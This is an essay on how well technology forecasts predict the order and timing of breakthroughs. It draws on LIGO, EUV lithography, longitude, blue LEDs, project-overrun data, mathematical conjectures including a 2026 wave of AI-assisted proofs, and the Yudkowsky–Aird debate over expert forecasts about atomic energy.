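LIGO's *Timeline* lists a 1972 MIT study that described a kilometre-scale instrument and estimated its sources of noise. By 1989 the project's leaders were proposing to build the detectors in two stages. Thorne and Weiss, two of the founders, recall that the first detectors would use proven technology and might detect waves, while more advanced ones would have a high probability of doing so. The results fit this forecast. The first detectors found nothing between 2002 and 2010, according to The Hans India's *Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory* (2016), and the upgraded ones detected a wave on 14 September 2015, according to APS News' *September 2015* (2025). Sensitivity was also a good measure of progress. A wave weakens in proportion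 to the distance it has travelled, so a detector twice as sensitive can search eight times the volume of space.

The predicted dates were less reliable. AIP reported at the time that Congress withheld construction money in 1990, providing only $500,000 for further research, and nearly withheld it again in 1991. A later revision extended construction from four years to seven. In 1981 Thorne had bet a fellow astrophysicist that somebody would detect gravitational waves before 2000, and he lost.

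LIGO competed with other laser detectors and older metal-bar detectors, whose builders could also measure their sensitivity. Neither LIGO nor Apollo competed with an approach that had no known path, so neither supports the claim that technologies with clear roadmaps arrive first. Apollo and the genome project do support the claim that clear roadmaps allow more precise predictions. LIGO supports that second claim only in part, because its founders predicted the necessary sensitivity much more accurately than the date they would succeed.

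### A roadmap that ran 13 years late

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres, while the best older machines use 193. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, recounts that in the mid-1990s the industry's roadmap called for a new kind of lithography by 2005. A consortium led by Intel planned to have an EUV machine in a factory in 2004, but the first products made with EUV didn't reach customers until 2019.

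Jos Benschop, who started the EUV programme at the Dutch company ASML in 1997, forecast volume production for 2006. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) quotes him later admitting that it was "13 years late". If he made the forecast in 1997, he expected the work to take nine years, but it took 22. Under the narrow spread that the earlier worked example assumed for a mapped route, the chance of a delay that long would be about one in 700.

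The engineers knew what to build but misjudged which part would be hardest. They expected it to be the optics, which the German company Zeiss sorted out fairly early. Producing enough light was much harder. A laser has to hit 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, twice each, to make a plasma that emits the right wavelength. ASML needed 250 watts of this light to print 125 wafers an hour, and it fell years behind its own targets. Light output was a good measure of progress, but it mostly served to show customers how late the machine was.

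In 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV fourth, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons and ions. Manufacturers later abandoned all three. As with the methods of producing bomb material, experts could describe these engineering projects in detail but could not reliably rank them.

Meanwhile, engineers kept improving the older machines. According to Nanowerk (2014), everyone in the industry thought 193-nanometre light was inadequate for printing much below 100 nanometres, and hoped 157-nanometre light would fill the gap until EUV arrived. Instead, engineers put water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image, and printed single layers in several passes. VerWey notes that this took them to the 45-nanometre generation of chips and beyond. The older light can even produce 7-nanometre chips, though this takes 34 steps, compared with nine for EUV.

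So for more than ten years, the industry met its goal through improvements that its planners had not counted on. This is only mild evidence against the claim that technologies with clear roadmaps arrive first, because the older machines were a mature technology rather than an approach with no known path, and because EUV did eventually take over the finest layers.

### Finding longitude at sea

The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so navigators can work out their longitude if they know the local time, which they get from the Sun, and the time at a fixed place such as Greenwich. Britain's Longitude Act of 1714 offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding longitude to within half a degree, which equals two minutes of time. To meet that standard on a six-week voyage, a clock could gain or lose no more than about three seconds a day.

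Astronomers proposed to use the Moon as the clock. It moves past the stars by about half a degree an hour, so a navigator could measure its angle from a star and look up the Greenwich time for that angle. They could list the steps: chart the stars, predict the Moon's motion, build an instrument that measures angles from a moving deck, and publish the tables. They could also calculate how accurate the tables and instrument had to be. The Moon crosses the stars about 27 times more slowly than the Earth turns, so an error in the angle makes the longitude wrong by 27 times as much. To find longitude within half a degree, they needed a combined accuracy of about a sixtieth of a degree.

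A sea clock looked much less promising. Isaac Newton told Parliament in 1714 that such a watch "hath not yet been made", as Conway Morris reports. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Solutions* (2014) explains that the best clocks had pendulums, which don't work on a rolling ship, and that temperature changes altered the metal parts and the oil.

John Harrison, a carpenter who taught himself clockmaking, spent decades on the problem. His first sea clock did well on a voyage home from Lisbon in 1736, and he promised a better one within two years. He finished it on time and then found a fundamental flaw. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, he worked on the third clock for 19 years. He succeeded with a different design, a large watch called H4 that ticked five times a second, although nobody in the 1750s thought of pocket watches as serious timekeepers. According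 to the Linda Hall Library, H4 lost five seconds in 80 days on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761. That is an error of about a fiftieth of a degree of longitude.

The Moon method matured in the same few years. Charles II had founded the Royal Observatory in 1675 largely to make it possible, but no tables were good enough until the German astronomer Tobias Mayer produced his in the 1750s. Nevil Maskelyne, a later Astronomer Royal, used them on a voyage to St Helena in 1761 and was one and a half degrees out, while sailors who estimated their position from speed and direction could be out by ten. *A (not so) brief history of lunar distances* (2020) reports that in February 1765 Maskelyne told the officials judging the prize that Mayer's printed tables always gave longitude to within a degree. The officials also confirmed that H4 had met the strictest limit in the Act on a second voyage, to Barbados.

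The clock was therefore slightly more accurate, but sailors could use the Moon sooner. Maskelyne's assistants had tables for 1767 ready by the end of 1766, whereas sea clocks stayed rare and expensive for decades, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *How did astronomers including Nevil Maskelyne, fifth Astronomer Royal, help solve the longitude problem?* Captain Cook used the Moon on his first voyage and also took sea clocks on his second. Navigators kept measuring the Moon until clocks became affordable in the mid-nineteenth century. As with machine translation, which route came first depends on whether the goal is the best performance or a method that ordinary users can obtain.

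Whether the clock counts as an unmapped route also depends on the date. It was one in 1714, but by 1742 Harrison had shown that a clock could work at sea. A note from January 1742, in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Copy of Sir Isaac Newton's opinion on methods for determining longitude*, lists twelve experts, including the astronomers Edmond Halley and James Bradley, who agreed that a watch would be the best method.

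### The wrong crystal for blue light

A light-emitting diode (LED) has two layers of semiconductor, one with spare electrons (n-type) and one with gaps for electrons to fall into (p-type). When current flows, electrons drop into the gaps and give off light, whose colour depends on the material. By the late 1960s, manufacturers were making red and green LEDs but not blue ones, which were needed to make white light.

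In the 1980s, the two main candidate materials for blue LEDs were zinc selenide and gallium nitride. Engineers grow such crystals on a base of another material, and if the spacing of the atoms doesn't match, many defects form in the crystal. Nakamura (2014), in *Background Story of the Invention of Efficient Blue InGaN Light Emitting Diodes*, gives the mismatch as 0.3% for zinc selenide and about 16% for gallium nitride. Most scientists thought an efficient, long-lasting LED needed fewer than 1,000 defects per square centimetre. Zinc selenide crystals met that requirement, while gallium nitride crystals had about a billion defects per square centimetre.

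Most groups therefore chose zinc selenide. At a Japanese conference in 1992, about 500 people attended the sessions on it, while about five, including the chair and the speaker, attended those on gallium nitride. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Physics recognizes research leading to high-brightness blue LEDs* mentions that researchers used zinc selenide to make a blue-green laser in the early 1990s. But zinc selenide devices wore out quickly because defects multiplied while the current was on.

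Gallium nitride gave off light well despite its defects, so nearly everybody had been judging progress by the wrong measure. Isamu Akasaki and Hiroshi Amano grew good crystals in 1986 by first covering the base with a thin layer of aluminium nitride. They later noticed that an electron beam improved the p-type layer, which nobody had been able to make properly. Shuji Nakamura worked out why in 1992. Hydrogen left over from growing the crystal was disabling the added magnesium, and heating alone drove it out. Nakamura had also spent a year and a half rebuilding his equipment most mornings and testing it in the afternoons. By 1994 he had a commercial blue LED, 12 times as bright as his first version of the design a year earlier.

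Gallium nitride had a partial roadmap. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Efficient blue light-emitting diodes leading to bright and energy-saving white light sources* (2014) quotes a 1973 review in which Jacques Pankove, a leading researcher, listed the two main goals as strain-free crystals and effective p-type material. These were the main obstacles, but nobody knew why the p-type layer failed or how long it would take to find out, and most groups soon gave up. Tsao (2015) calls the blue LED an extreme case of a breakthrough that the science of the day seemed to discourage. Nakamura said he chose gallium nitride because few people had published on it, so he could write enough papers to earn a doctorate. He had no confidence that he would invent a blue LED.

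The material with the clearer roadmap did not come first, even though perhaps a hundred times as many researchers worked on it, so a lack of effort does not explain the result.

### What did the successful roadmaps have in common?

The genome, Apollo and LIGO teams all began with something small that worked. Biologists had sequenced whole viruses, and astronauts had been into space. According to the LIGO chronology, a prototype with 40-metre arms could already detect movements in 1991 as small as the full-size instrument would need to. Nobody had a small working fusion reactor in 1976 or an emulated worm in 2008. But a small success helps only if the remaining work is of the same kind. Sequencing a longer genome takes more of the same chemical reactions, whereas the builders of METEO, which translated weather forecasts, found that aircraft manuals posed new problems.

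These teams also measured something close to what they wanted. Lowering the cost per base almost directly brought the genome sequence closer, and a more sensitive detector could find more gravitational waves. By contrast, the density of defects in a crystal was only an indirect measure of whether it would make a bright, durable LED. Fusion's triple product measures a real requirement for a power station, but it leaves out most of the others.

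Funding for the genome project and LIGO lasted, although it was not entirely steady. The genome project got less than it asked for and LIGO came close to getting nothing, but neither had the long shortfall that fusion did.

EUV had all of these advantages and was still 13 years late. Researchers projected the first images in the 1980s, light output was a sensible measure of progress, and Intel paid for the work when the US government stopped. In 2012 ASML's three main customers committed another $6 billion. These conditions may help a project with a clear roadmap succeed eventually without making its planned date reliable.

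The sample is also very small and far from random, since the genome project, Apollo and LIGO are famous because they succeeded. Even if three mapped projects had been chosen at random and all had succeeded, the true success rate could easily be well below 100%. A rate of 37% would produce that result one time in twenty. Having to work only once, at almost any price, might also explain the three projects' success just as well as having a roadmap. EUV machines, blue LEDs and fusion plants, by contrast, have to run for years and pay for themselves.

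## What do larger samples of projects and forecasts show?

In large samples of weapon programmes, construction projects and published predictions, plans are more reliable when they use technology that already works, and forecasts made more than ten years ahead usually miss the date. These findings partly support the precision claim. The order claim is still untested on this scale, because nobody has compared many mapped and unmapped routes to the same goals.

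### What a few famous races leave out

Most attempts to build something new fail, and people soon forget them, so somebody who studies only the eventual successes won't see how many others tried much the same idea and failed. The essay *Timing Technology* gives many examples from the computer industry. Engineers imagined virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough for it, and many developers tried it too early. Google was one of many search engines, and Facebook came after Friendster. The essay argues that forecasters often predict correctly what will happen but not when.

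Suppose laboratories try 100 mapped approaches and 1,000 unmapped ones, and 50 of each kind work. A historian who knew only about the successes would think the two kinds were equally promising, although a mapped approach was ten times as likely to work.

Failures probably go unrecorded most often when the work had no roadmap. The European translation project Eurotra had a budget and a published schedule, so anyone can look up what it failed to deliver, but a researcher who spends three years on an idea that goes nowhere may leave no record. Histories therefore tend to make work without a roadmap look more successful than it was.

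Hindsight distorts the record in the opposite direction, because it makes a successful route look as if it had been mapped in advance. Students who read about AlphaFold today learn about sequence databases, contacts and neural networks in a sensible order, and could easily mistake that order for a plan. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

The best-known cases in which another approach overtook a mapped route also all involve neural networks. They overtook brain emulation, protein simulation and grammar rules within about ten years, helped each time by cheaper computing and better training methods. Because the three cases share these causes, they are closer to one observation than to three.

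### Weapons and construction projects

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Defense Department's most expensive weapon programmes every year. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) covered 62 programmes worth more than $950 billion. The auditors checked whether each programme's main technologies were mature when development began, meaning roughly that a prototype had already worked in realistic conditions. Costs had risen by 32.3% in programmes that began with immature technologies and by 2.6% in those that began with mature ones. A year earlier, GAO had reviewed 52 programmes and found that research and development costs grew by an average of 34.9% in those that began with immature technologies.

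The gap is large, but only about ten of the 62 programmes (16%) had fully mature technologies at the start. GAO chose the 62 partly because Congress was interested in them, and Congress may take more interest in programmes that are in trouble. Many were unfinished, so their costs could still rise. The programmes with immature technologies were probably more ambitious in other ways too, and some programmes have run badly late after declaring their technologies mature. GAO expected immature technologies to cause delays as well, but these figures measure cost overruns, which are only a rough guide to how late a project will be.

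In its 2026 assessment of 104 programmes, GAO again recommended that those meant to deliver weapons quickly start with mature technologies.

GAO compared only programmes that had plans and schedules. A detailed roadmap can still depend on technology that nobody has made to work, as the roadmaps for fusion in 1976 and brain emulation in 2008 did. GAO's results are a reason to distrust the dates in such roadmaps, even if they list every step.

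Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects in 136 countries. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) compares final costs with the estimates, after inflation. These are some of the averages:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Information technology | 73% |
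| Rail | 39% |
| Roads | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Solar power | 1% |

Engineers have known how to build nuclear power stations since the 1950s, yet the stations cost on average more than twice the estimate, so knowing the steps is evidently not enough to keep a project on budget. Flyvbjerg attributes this to a lack of practice, since every station is close to a one-off. Practice was also the advantage that solar power had over fusion. Some projects overrun by far more than the average. Among information technology projects, 18% ran more than 50% over budget, and the average overrun in that group was 447%.

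Flyvbjerg could include only projects with usable records, and he has not published the full database, so other researchers can't easily check the figures. The bigger limitation for the precision claim is that the sample contains almost no projects without a known path, since nobody approves a budget for a railway without knowing how to build one.

### Forecasts scored decades later

Published forecasts cover a wider range of technologies. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright assessed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in all other fields, according to a summary in Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military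 Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). Albright attributed the difference to steady, continuing trends in the technologies that computers depend on.

Kott and Perconti found a similar pattern in predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. Overall accuracy was "quite high", and it was much higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects. They extracted 81 statements from five sources, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments of these statements. A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had tested the system, put it on sale or begun using it, even experimentally.

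The assessors scored harshly in some ways. They treated cautious statements, such as that something might be possible if research went well, as flat predictions, and they scored everything roughly two years before the deadline. But they could also give partial credit, and they counted a technology that arrived in 2001 the same as one that arrived in 2018. The study is therefore better evidence that people could foresee what would exist by 2020 than that they could predict when it would arrive.

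Computing, the field with the best-known roadmap, does best in both studies. This seems to support the precision claim, but the speed of progress in computing could also explain it. Both lists consist of things that forecasters expected to happen, and people who predict that everything will happen will be right most often in the fastest-moving field, because more of what they imagine there comes true. A fairer test would include things that the forecasters expected not to happen. Kott and Perconti mention a rare example, in which researchers in 1981 predicted that nine developments in mental health care would occur within thirty years and that nine others would not. The researchers were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

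Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested dates more directly in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy of technology forecasts* (2013). They used forecasts that named a year and allowed an error of up to 30% of the forecast period, so a forecast made ten years ahead could be three years early or late. Kott and Perconti report that 38–39% of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead met this standard, but only 14% of the longer ones did, even though they were allowed more years of error.

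If forecasts are too early as often as they are too late, and their errors follow a lognormal curve, a success rate of 38% implies a log-standard deviation of about 0.6. The long-range forecasts' rate of 14% implies about 1.75. The earlier worked example used 0.3 for the mapped route, which would put 69% of forecasts within the limits, and 1.2 for the unmapped route, which would put 20% within them. The long-range forecasts therefore did worse than even the unmapped route. Some of the implied spread is probably bias, since forecasts that are consistently too early also miss.

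Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than twenty years ahead as outliers, so the 14% figure does not cover horizons as long as those of the fusion and emulation roadmaps. They also did not separate technologies with roadmaps from those without, so their results do not test the precision claim.

Accuracy also depends on which event is being forecast. Kott and Perconti also cite Halal's forecasts of when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Those made ten years ahead were typically off by only one to three years. Many of the technologies presumably existed already, in which case the forecasters had to predict sales rather than discoveries. That would fit GAO's finding that projects are more predictable when the technology already works.

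### How major inventions first appeared

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) studies inventions, using possible examples of sudden technological progress collected by AI Impacts, the research group where Korzekwa worked. Members of the public suggested many of the cases. The group paid most attention to those with a clear measure of performance, so the sample favours technologies with one feature of a clear roadmap.

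In Korzekwa's examples, theory, trial and error or failed attempts came before the first working version, but he did not count how often each did. Physicists had worked out much of the theory of the atomic bomb before they tested one. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident. The first transatlantic telegraph cable went into service only after ships had lost several lengths of cable at sea.

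Korzekwa noticed that experts nearly always disagreed about which methods would work until one of them did. Few of the people racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work, and doubts about penicillin delayed it by about ten years. If this is typical, even technologies that are about to arrive may rarely have a roadmap that most experts accept. But Korzekwa also thought that these researchers agreed on the outlines of their problems and "mostly knew what they didn't know", so it is hard to say how many of the successful technologies had no known path.

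He also found that the first version of a technology is almost always poor. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic, for instance, was slower than a fast sailing ship. Later versions often improved quickly. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and about every six months in the fifteen years after the laser was invented. Anyone studying arrival dates would have to decide whether to count a first version that barely works.

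Korzekwa said that he had not tested the patterns statistically and that there was roughly a 50% chance that at least one was mostly wrong.

### How long do mathematical problems stay open?

Unsolved mathematical problems are probably the purest examples of goals with no known path. Their statements are exact and a proof settles them, so there is little argument about whether one has been solved. Mathematicians can rarely say how much work is left.

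Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes data that AI Impacts gathered from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved each conjecture, then used a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimator to work out what fraction remained open after a given time. The method keeps unsolved conjectures in the calculation for as long as they have been open, so the result does not depend only on the successes. The fraction still open after *t* years closely followed

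$$S(t) = 2^{-t/117}$$

In this model, half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years. The chance of a solution in any one year is $1 - 2^{-1/117}$, or about 0.6%, however long the problem has been open. A project with a clear roadmap, by contrast, should get closer to completion with each step.

The average wait works out to 169 years. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, took 167 years, so such a long wait was not unusual, though the close match is a coincidence.

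Wikipedia's conjectures are not a fair sample of all conjectures. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, and that especially difficult problems tend to become famous. There is also little data on the longest waits.

Binder (2026) used a different method in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* and got a similar rate. He ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. From 1975 to 2025, mathematicians solved about 1% of the top 300 each year, and the most famous problems were about as likely to be solved as the others.

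Nobody could say which problem would be solved next, but the overall rate of solutions was quite predictable. Mathematicians solved 54 of the top hundred over those 51 years, or slightly more than one a year. If the solutions were independent, chance alone would produce a year with four or more about once every 45 years. The highest number in any year was four, in 1984 and 2008.

### The break of 2026

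The pattern then ended abruptly. Binder counted 32 of the top hundred problems resolved in six months, by AI systems or by mathematicians working with them. At the old rate, he should have found one at most. The last column of this table shows the pace since May as a yearly rate:

| Rank | Solved 1975–2025 | Yearly rate | Solved since May 2026 | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
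| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

In Binder's data, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. These figures don't support some mathematicians' suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving that something is always true.

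Lists of solved problems are a selected sample because they leave out failed attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems, from about 4,000 that the company had given its model. The model completely solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of everything it tried, and solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%, which shows how much the rate depends on which problems people include. Still, the problems the model fully solved would have taken several years at the old pace. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

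A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November. Armstrong and colleagues had used the problem in 2014 as an example of an insight nobody could forecast. A forecaster who relied on historical rates that year would have given it a 7–11% chance of being solved by 2026. People with far more recent information did not do much better. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, a list that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. The historical rate would have implied about 1% over a few months, so they had already allowed for much faster progress.

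There may be a second proof. On the day of the announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil revealed a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI and had shown it to colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is right, people were also close to solving the problem without AI, and nearly all forecasters outside Masullo's small circle of colleagues had no way of knowing.

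The old rate was stable for fifty years because the way people found proofs changed slowly. The problems seemed independent of one another, but solving any of them depended on the supply of mathematical ideas. When AI increased that supply, problems in unrelated subjects were solved at around the same time. In 2025 it was sensible to bet that a ten-year engineering project would finish before somebody proved a particular famous conjecture, since only about one in ten was normally solved in a decade. Almost a third of the top 300 were solved within the following year.

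However, mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can attempt thousands of problems without a laboratory and can often check its own answers. Developing a new battery or drug with no known path still requires experiments, which take time however good the idea is.

### The study nobody has done

GAO and Flyvbjerg measured mapped projects, while the data on conjectures cover unmapped problems. The collections of forecasts include both kinds without labeling them. To test whether mapped routes succeed first, researchers would need many goals that each have at least one mapped and one unmapped route, with the routes classified before anyone knew which succeeded first.

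Researchers could build such a dataset from old documents. They would pick goals at random from Kahn and Wiener's list and from government research plans and review articles from, say, 1970, 1980 and 1990, including goals that nobody has reached. For each goal, they would then search the grant records and conference proceedings of the time for every approach that somebody was seriously pursuing. This search would be tedious, but without it the dataset would again leave out abandoned approaches that had no roadmap.

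At least two other people would independently classify each route, using only documents from before the cut-off date. They would record how many of the remaining steps the documents listed and how many had a measure of progress, because a yes-or-no answer would hide cases like AlphaFold's. Hindsight would be hard to keep out, since the classifiers would probably know, for example, that fusion is late. Choosing obscure goals would help, and so might using a language model trained only on text from before the cut-off to classify the routes.

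The researchers would also record each route's funding and the dates of its first demonstration and first practical use. They would need both dates because one route can be demonstrated first and the other used first, as arguably happened with longitude. Pairs in which neither route has arrived cannot yet show which comes first, but they should stay in the data, as unsolved conjectures do in the Kaplan–Meier method.

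In the earlier worked example, the mapped route came first 63% of the time. If that were the true rate, researchers would need about 115 finished pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if many of the outcomes had a common cause, such as the arrival of neural networks.

The same data could test the precision claim if the researchers also collected predicted dates and compared them with the actual ones. There may be few predictions for unmapped routes, because people who don't know the steps often decline to give a date. Surveys that asked experts for one anyway would fill some of the gaps. Researchers could run a cleaner test by registering pairs of routes and forecasts now, before anyone knows the outcomes, but many of the results would take decades to arrive.

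## Does not knowing how to build something mean it is far off?

A technology that nobody knows how to build is usually far off, but mainly because most hard goals take a long time to reach. Experts often see no way to do something until shortly before somebody does it, so their not knowing how is fairly weak evidence about when it will happen.

Anyone who expects a technology with a clear roadmap to arrive first must also believe that one with no known path will take longer. Many people infer this directly from the fact that nobody knows how to build it.

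### Why expect a long wait?

The best argument that a technology is far off when nobody knows how to build it starts with the historical record. Before 2026, for instance, anyone who predicted that a particular famous problem in mathematics would still be open in ten years was right about nine times out of ten.

A goal may also depend on several missing ideas. Suppose researchers take 20 years on average to find each one, with the same chance of success every year, and have to find them in order. If one idea is missing, they have a 39% chance of finding it within ten years. If three are missing, the chance of finding them all in that time is 1.4%. If it then takes another five years to test the ideas and build something with them, the chance of finishing within ten years falls to 22% with one missing idea and 0.2% with three.

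Room-temperature superconductors are an example of a long wait. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance, in 1911, in mercury cooled to about −269 °C. Physicists still have no material that superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Some hydrogen compounds superconduct close to room temperature, but only at more than a million times atmospheric pressure. In 2023 a Korean team announced that a material called LK-99 superconducted at room temperature and ordinary pressure, but within weeks other laboratories found that it did not.

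Yet superconductivity research also had a sudden jump. The record temperature rose by about 19 degrees between 1911 and 1973. It then rose by about 70 degrees in little more than a year after the 1986 discovery in Zurich that later gave fusion engineers stronger magnets. In 1985 nobody knew how to make a superconductor that worked in liquid nitrogen, or one that worked at room temperature. The first took two years, but after more than forty years nobody still knows how to make the second.

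### Yudkowsky's reply

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) responds to people who wanted to postpone work on AI safety until the technology was clearly close. Yudkowsky argued that when experts say "fifty years", they often mean only that they don't see how to do it. Not seeing how feels the same whether success is fifty years away or two, because it is a fact about the expert's knowledge. He did not claim that whatever experts dismiss is about to happen, since people also said that powered flight was decades away when it really was. But he argued that knowing a technology is decades away requires knowing which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find, and people rarely know that until the technology is nearly complete.

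Yudkowsky gave two further reasons for distrusting such forecasts. The date a technology arrives depends on the people who know most about it, while most forecasters have only average knowledge of the field. People also judge difficulty by the tools they have now. He estimated that machine learning tools had improved so quickly that a single graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

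At a conference where well-known AI researchers had agreed that human-level AI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One predicted that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, questions that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs scored 50–60% at the time. They reached about 70% within months but passed 90% only in 2019, so the prediction seems to have held, though not by much. Yudkowsky objected that anyone able to rule things out for decades should have had plenty of two-year predictions ready.

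He also cited a survey of 352 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave an even chance of it within 44 years. Others were asked when machines could take over every occupation, and they gave an even chance of that within 121 years. The questions are so similar that the 77-year gap suggests most respondents had no worked-out forecast.

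### What did the insiders say?

Yudkowsky's historical evidence comes from people who were close to success. He wrote that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. The only evidence for the remark is Wilbur's account in a 1908 speech to a French flying club. Wilbur also said that he had distrusted himself and "avoided all predictions" ever since (Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*).

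Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, replies to Yudkowsky and to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had used the same cases. He points out that Wright may have embellished the story, or may only have been venting frustration in 1901. Frustration seems plausible, since the brothers' glider produced much less lift that summer than they had calculated from published tables.

The years after 1903 are better evidence for Yudkowsky's point about average knowledge. By October 1905 the Wrights could circle in the air for half an hour. According to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*, they then stopped flying until 1908, still unknown to the press and public. Anyone who called flight impossible in those years did so after the Wrights had already flown.

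Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed atomic power in a speech on 11 September 1933. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be "moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a more careful version, in which he ruled out atomic power "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". But elsewhere in the speech he said that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

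Rutherford had good reasons for his doubts. Physicists in his laboratory had split lithium atoms with protons. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. With protons of one million electronvolts, they put in about six million times as much energy as they got out. Rutherford was judging the goal by the tools he had, as Yudkowsky would expect.

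The speech irritated Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany. While crossing a London street, he realised that if an element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction could sustain itself. Ord writes that this happened the next morning, but Szilard later wasn't sure even of the month. Aird thinks the failed forecast is less surprising because it provoked the idea that refuted it. A commenter objected that this makes technology even harder to predict, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen his speech's effect on Szilard.

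Szilard also didn't know which element to use. He tried beryllium and then indium. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent, because he had failed. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up the experiment that revealed fission in uranium. Szilard cancelled his letter five weeks later. This is a stronger example than any of Yudkowsky's, because hardly anyone had thought more about chain reactions than Szilard, and he gave up just as the discovery he needed was made.

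Enrico Fermi's doubts about a nuclear chain reaction concerned how many neutrons fission releases, which nobody had measured. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement of the Problem* explains that fission must release enough neutrons to replace those that escape or that uranium and impurities absorb without fission. In early 1939, physicists did not know whether it released any. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, says that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, answered 10 percent.

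Yudkowsky presents Fermi's 10% estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. The arithmetic is fair, but Fermi was estimating whether a chain reaction could happen, not when, and he had to reconsider within weeks. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* recounts that in March 1939 Fermi's and Szilard's experiments both found about two neutrons emitted for each one absorbed. Aird adds that 10% may have been a reasonable estimate, since things with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky also recalls that Fermi later said useful power from fission was fifty years off, but admits he has no citation.

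By that October, Szilard (1939), in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, could tell a government committee that the experiment would need about 100 tonnes of graphite and 10–20 tonnes of uranium oxide. He warned that nobody could forecast with any assurance whether it would work. Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942, using about three times as much graphite. Within a year of the discovery of fission, a technology with no known path had become something close to an engineering project.

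### Forty years of predictions

Aird's main objection is that Yudkowsky and Ord probably chose cases that suited their argument. Someone looking for experts' mistakes could find four good examples whether experts were right 1% or 99% of the time.

Badash and colleagues collected a fairer sample, at least for atomic energy, because they looked for predictions of every kind from the four decades before fission. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky thought in 1922 that people would certainly harness the atom, though it might happen soon or take a century. In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected it to happen after travel to the Moon, but it happened about a quarter of a century before. Einstein called the effort fruitless in 1934. Frédéric Joliot-Curie was confident of success in 1935, and about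 a month later Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become".

Bohr said this less than three years before the discovery of fission, and he knew as much about the nucleus as anybody. The early optimists were just as wrong about the date, so the record gives no reason to trust hopeful forecasts either. Even knowing what was missing didn't help much. In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau remarked that the problem would be solved if somebody found a reaction that neutrons could start and that released more neutrons, but he could not tell whether such a reaction existed.

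### Birds, brains and engines

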